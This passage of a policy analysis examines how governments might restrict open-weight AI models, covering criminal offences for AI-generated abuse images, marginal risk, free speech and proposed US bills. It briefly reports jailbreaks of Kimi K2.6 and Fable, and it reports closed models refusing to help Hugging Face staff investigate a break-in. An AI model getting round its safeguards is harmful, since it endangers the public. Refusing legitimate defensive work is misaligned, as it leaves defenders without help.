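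Commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 inference mechanisms, but the top rating means only that a large provider uses the technology for some purpose. Cloud companies keep billing records, for example, but they designed them to charge customers, not to catch those who lie. The hardware survey's results are less encouraging, because the mechanisms that an international treaty would need most, such as secure metering, are among the least mature.

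He then considers who might try to defeat each inference mechanism, using three levels of skill and resources and four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model for others, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. The 15 mechanisms hold up only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, though controls on a provider's platform can survive.

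The ratings don't cover consumer hardware. Ansari based them on evidence from four large vendors and treats models on private machines as a limit on how far the results apply. His table of roles shows why the results would be hard to extend. A person with an open-weight model on a laptop is the deployer, the user and sometimes the fine-tuner, so a mechanism that needs the deployer's help against the user has no separate deployer to provide it.

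### Offences of making, possessing and using

Criminal law applies to a person wherever their model runs, even if no one can switch the model off and no company cooperates. Legislators have used it mainly against sexual images.

| Law | What it covers | Maximum penalty | Status | Covers someone who shares nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Crime and Policing Bill | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool built to create child abuse images | 5 years in prison | Government bill introduced in February 2025 | Yes |
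| EU, amended AI Act | Supplying AI systems that create child abuse images or intimate images without consent, and using them professionally | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Not if the use is purely personal |
| US, Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, or threatening to | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the victim is a minor | In force since May 2025 | No |

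The British offence is unusual because it covers the tool as well as the images. The bill defines the tool as anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program or electronic information, which is wide enough to include model weights. A general image model doesn't qualify merely because someone could misuse it, but a version fine-tuned to create such images does. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce these images, since testers could otherwise break the law.

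British law already punishes making an indecent image of a child with up to ten years in prison, including a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph. The tool offence lets police act when they find the model but no images. A 2025 Act also made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if the creator never shows it to anyone.

The EU's ban applies mainly to companies. It covers systems made to produce these images and systems that a provider puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent users from producing them. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited uses. It is less clear what the ban means for a developer that publishes only weights, because the Act treats a model as one component of a system. It is also unclear what would count as a reasonable measure, given how easily users can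 disable a filter. Leaving sexual images out of the training data would last longer than a filter. Stability AI did this with its second version of Stable Diffusion in 2022, then relaxed the data filter after users complained about the results.

Because the AI Act puts no duties on private use, only national criminal law can punish someone who uses a banned system at home. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish manipulated sexual images of a person without their consent. Member states can decide whether to punish creating such images.

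In the United States, the Take It Down Act treats a realistic computer-generated image like a real one, but the crime is publishing it or threatening to publish it. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, a rule enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.

An older federal law covers obscene images of child abuse, including drawings and computer-generated images. Producing or distributing them carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possessing them usually carries up to 10. A federal judge dismissed the possession charge against the Wisconsin man who used Stable Diffusion, on constitutional grounds, but let the production and distribution charges go ahead.

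### How an offence on a private device comes to light

Police nearly always learn of these offences from something that happened outside the device. In the Wisconsin case, it was a report from Instagram. In October 2024, a court jailed a Bolton man for 18 years. He had used software with an AI function to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. He sold the images in online chat rooms and offered them to an undercover police officer.

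One arrest can lead to others when the images are shared. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who made such images with AI and ran a website where subscribers paid a small sum for a password. By the following February, Europol and police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. The subscribers were exposed by the traces they left when paying for and using his site, not by their own computers.

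Other cases begin by accident. Police may search a computer for evidence of a different crime, or a partner or repair technician may find the files and report them. Forensic examiners can then look for the model and the prompts. The British bill also allows border officers to make a traveller unlock a phone, but only if they reasonably suspect that the traveller poses a sexual risk to children.

A person who downloads a model, uses it alone and tells nobody gives the police no such reason. The British offence applies equally to private users and sellers, but sellers are easier to detect because they have to find customers, some of whom will be undercover police officers.

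## The dispute over restricting open weights

Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, nobody can recall it, and the police will rarely find someone who uses it alone. People who fear serious misuse therefore concentrate on the moment before a developer publishes the weights. The most defensible version of their case concerns only the most dangerous models:

1. Some open-weight models will soon make a catastrophe, such as a deliberate pandemic, much easier to cause.
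2. Safeguards in published weights don't last.
3. Nobody can undo publication.
4. A rule against publishing such models would keep them from enough dangerous people to matter.
5. The harm prevented would outweigh the benefits lost.
6. Therefore, governments should be able to block the publication of those models.

### Marginal risk

Critics of the first premise ask what an attacker could do without the new model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk:

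- marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 10 of 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with the tools they already have, and 14 would succeed if they could also use a new model. The model's marginal risk is the four additional successful attacks, even if all 14 attackers use it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat, then estimates the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the added risk, estimates how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions. The researchers found that existing studies of threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons were insufficient to establish the marginal risk. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration,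 part of the US Commerce Department, made a similar comparison and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to keep monitoring the risks so that it could act later.

Open-weight models are now more usefully compared with closed models, which are some months ahead, than with search engines. The search engine comparison was natural in 2024, but open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 have since completed complex cyberattacks in tests, which no search engine can do. Anthropic made the comparison between open and closed models in June, when it defended Fable by pointing out that Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code.

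The marginal risk of an open release should be measured against what attackers can get from a closed model with its safeguards in place. Comparing only the two models' abilities can understate that risk. For example, if a hosted model could explain how to make a virus more infectious but its provider blocks 99% of such requests, most attackers can't get that help. Publishing an equally capable model would give it to them.

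In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that a government should be allowed to block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but he expected that one eventually would.

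The first premise is therefore still a forecast. Supporters of restriction reply that waiting for a disaster to confirm the forecast would defeat the purpose of restriction, and that tests before release can provide the evidence instead.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

The safeguards of closed models fail too, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable, but Anthropic could respond by adding a classifier to its service. In 2026 the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and, by its own account, got the model to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News reports that Mindgard alerted Moonshot but received no reply. Moonshot could fix its own service, but not the copies other people run.

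A better objection to the second premise is that developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This method works better than other defences built into a model, but determined people can put the knowledge back, and the method may do little against hacking.

In July 2026 a group of technology companies argued in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that open weights make society safer overall. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many teams can find and fix more flaws than a few closed developers can. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, closed models refused to help its staff, which supports the point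 about defenders.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed this a few days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, even with an effort like the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed.

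The case for open weights is probably stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and publish a fix within days, although some customers will be slow to install it. Nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen that quickly.

### Whether a release rule would reduce access

Critics say an American rule restricting open weights would apply to the wrong developers. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. If American developers stopped publishing weights, an attacker could still download a Chinese model. Just Security adds that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China's.

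Supporters of a rule reply that governments can still act at what Khawam calls chokepoints, mainly chips and unpublished weights. This may delay the next dangerous model, but it isn't a rule on release. Supporters also argue that only a few companies can train the most capable models, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those companies. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. DeepSeek's release policy suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees a reason for restraint.

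Without such an agreement, the fourth premise is weak. An American rule might still matter if an American company were about to publish a model well beyond the best Chinese one, but in late 2026 American open-weight models are behind Chinese ones.

Amodei points out that banning legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals. Such a ban might serve a different purpose, protecting those businesses from hidden faults or dependence on China.

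### What companies and governments want

The companies' letter is dated 24 July. CBS News reported more than 70 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. He reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that OpenAI signed late. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

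Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a model, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out servers, and DoorDash uses Chinese models because they are cheap. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones disappeared. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

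In his statement, Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, whether or not it publishes them. He proposes keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

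Amodei had gone further in June, when he said that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. Only the power to block would matter for open weights, because a release can be reversed only if the model is hosted.

Amodei and the signatories therefore agree that governments shouldn't ban open weights as a category. They disagree about when evidence is needed. He wants tests to settle the question before release, while the companies want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works for fraud, because the authorities can learn from early cases, but it works poorly for a pandemic.

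Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues against open weights on economic grounds, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) singles out this claim for scrutiny. The mechanism is plausible because hosts competing to serve the same free model push its price towards the cost of computing. But a developer can still charge more for abilities that no open model has yet matched. How much investment falls depends on whether a lead of several months is long enough to recover the cost of training. For someone who wants AI development to slow down, this effect would count in favour of open weights.

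The congressional committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere want fewer Chinese models and more American ones. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the 12 recommendations in their November report. They include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems.

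The committees also propose a national open-weight initiative. The government would supply computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would buy the resulting models. Developers would get lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren sees this access as a possible framework for legal distillation, which he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose. He supports the initiative but finds the report's account of the security risks vague, since any AI system might have faults that tests miss. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

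Other American proposals would discourage Chinese models without banning them. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, says officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

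China's leaders present openness as a service to other countries. On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council. Three months later, two Chinese ministries proposed export licences for the most advanced models. These positions are compatible if Beijing wants to encourage open models while keeping the power to restrict the most advanced ones.

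### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone publishes. A law that requires a licence to release weights is such a rule if weights are speech. If they are only a working part of a machine, the government has much more freedom to restrict their release.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. People don't read the 32 billion numbers in the example model to learn what Alibaba's engineers think. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

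An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression and they represent expressive activity. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government purpose and a rule narrowly tailored to it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. It does not regard a chatbot's answers as communication from one human to another, because the model can express opinions that nobody at the company holds, but it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

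Courts have dealt with similar questions about ordinary software. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program online. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that he sued and won, first before a federal judge and then, in 1999, before an appeals court panel. The court withdrew the panel's opinion for a rehearing, but the government loosened its rules before it took place, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but that Congress could restrict it because of what it did when someone ran it. Weights seem closer to that program than to a pamphlet, though no court has settled the question.

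In court, the reason for a restriction could matter as much as the nature of weights. A rule triggered by 10^26 FLOP of training compute applies regardless of what a model can say. A rule triggered by good answers about viruses depends on the content of those answers, which could lead a court to treat it more strictly. The compute rule might therefore be easier to defend, even though it measures danger less accurately.

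A narrow rule could survive even strict scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling purpose. The government would still have to show that the rule would help, and a judge might ask why an American developer should be stopped from publishing a model when anyone could download an equivalent Chinese one.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Supreme Court decisions indicate what those protections would be. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any ban before the ruling must be brief, and that the judge must decide promptly. Other decisions require narrow and definite licensing criteria, so that officials can't refuse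 a license because they dislike the applicant.

For weights, this could mean published tests and pass marks, a deadline of perhaps 60 days, and automatic permission to release if the agency missed that deadline. To block a release, the agency would have to persuade a judge, who would need access to any classified evidence. The June order against Fable had none of these.

These protections would have drawbacks. A judge with little scientific training might have to rule quickly on a dangerous model, and such a model could receive automatic permission for release because an agency was short of staff. But the protections would also give developers some defence against an official who wanted to punish them or favour their competitors.

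### Models that no foreign government can switch off

Foreign customers lost access to Fable because of a dispute between an American company and its government. Some countries and companies want to be safe from such disputes, an aim often called digital sovereignty. This gives them a reason, largely unrelated to price, to oppose restrictions on open weights. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty and whether anyone could implement one.

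But free weights can create a different dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecoms, because companies give away the weights and sell the products and services around them. A ministry that builds its systems around Kimi K3 can keep its copy forever, but it depends on Moonshot for the successor, which Beijing could refuse to license under its draft rules. The ministry also needs data-centre chips, and an American government might not let it replace them.

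These dependencies take effect much more slowly than the withdrawal of a hosted model. A ministry that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years. Open weights therefore remove the most sudden danger and leave time to deal with the others.

Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" as the practical alternative to complete independence. A country would list what it depends on at each level, from chips to applications, spread its purchases among several suppliers, and insist on standards that let it switch between them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a "third stack", in which middle powers build on open-source models and varied hardware instead of relying on the United States or China. This would work only if enough countries agreed on standards and bought together.

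The sovereignty argument is strong against a ban on all open weights but much weaker against a rule covering only the most dangerous models. A tax office, for example, doesn't need a model that can help someone make a virus more infectious. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, which favours open models for Europe, argues that these models benefit sovereignty only if Europe also spends on safety. A testing rule would still raise a sovereignty problem if the US or Chinese government ran the tests, because other countries would need a foreign government's approval for each new model.

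### Testing, delay and vetted access

Between a ban and unrestricted release there are three main proposals, which a government or developer could combine.

**Release conditional on testing.** Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer may release a model more widely after risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving developers antitrust protection in return for open-weight releases. The leading American laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Those that accepted it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

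Because publication is permanent and a delay isn't, even a fairly small chance of disaster can justify a test. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 units a month for 24 months, and has a probability p of being dangerous enough to cause harm worth 1,000 units. A three-month test would catch every dangerous model. The expected values are:

- publish now: 240 − 1,000p
- test first: 210 × (1 − p)

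Testing is the better choice if p is above about 3.8%, or above about 0.3% if the harm is ten times as large. Real tests also miss some dangers, which makes them less valuable. Amodei's June proposal to require tests above a compute threshold would leave out most models that run at home. His July statement refers instead to "sufficiently capable" models, which could include small ones if there were a cheap way to identify them.

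Delaying the release of weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, helps if defenders can use the time. Six months is long enough to correct many software flaws but not to develop and distribute most vaccines. The benefit also shrinks if a competitor publishes an equally capable model during the delay. A fixed schedule like the Manhattan Institute's would at least make the wait predictable for businesses.

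Vetted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, could be given access to a version of a model that the public couldn't use. Petropoulos and colleagues compare this to restricted medical databases, and caution that applying the idea to AI would take careful new design. Giving approved users accounts on a server is safer than giving them copies of the weights, which could leak.

Vetting also gives power to whoever decides which users to approve. SAN reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, with the American government approving customers one at a time. A foreign hospital or a critical researcher might wait a long time for approval under such a system. Vetting suits a few dangerous abilities better than a general-purpose model, which millions of people have ordinary reasons to use.

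Amodei hopes that new training methods will reduce the conflict and cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. If a developer could reliably separate the dangerous abilities, it could publish the rest of the model and keep those abilities for vetted users.

### Bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires a developer to pass a safety test before publishing weights. The table covers the main proposals, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The last column gives their probable effect, which will depend on the final wording.

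| Proposal | Main powers and duties | Probable effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and independent audits, with emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Could stop a developer from publishing a model, but not recall copies |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a government power to block unsafe releases | Could stop publication of the most advanced models |
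| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut down their AI systems | Impossible to satisfy for copies on other people's machines |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing led by a federal standards agency, and a ban on software meant to bypass safety controls | Might cover models that someone has modified to remove safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Would stop some future releases |

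The kill-switch bill's effect on open weights depends mostly on how it defines a company's "AI systems". If the term includes every copy of a model the company has published, the bill would in effect ban the companies it covers from publishing model weights. If the term includes only the systems a company runs itself, the bill would have almost no effect on open weights.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would cover a model's development, deployment or internal use. An order could stop a planned release only if publishing weights counts as deployment and the Commerce Secretary acts in time. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would base duties on what a system can do. It could therefore cover a model that falls below the compute thresholds in California and New York, but its main duties are for companies that train the largest and most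 capable models.

The Senate draft comes closest to a rule on release. It would let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. If weights are speech, that may not satisfy *Freedman*, which requires the government to start the case. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

Congress is also considering how to promote open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. That bill and the House committees' initiative would increase the number of open-weight models in circulation, while the Senate draft could keep the most dangerous models out of circulation.

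Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is already revising the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.
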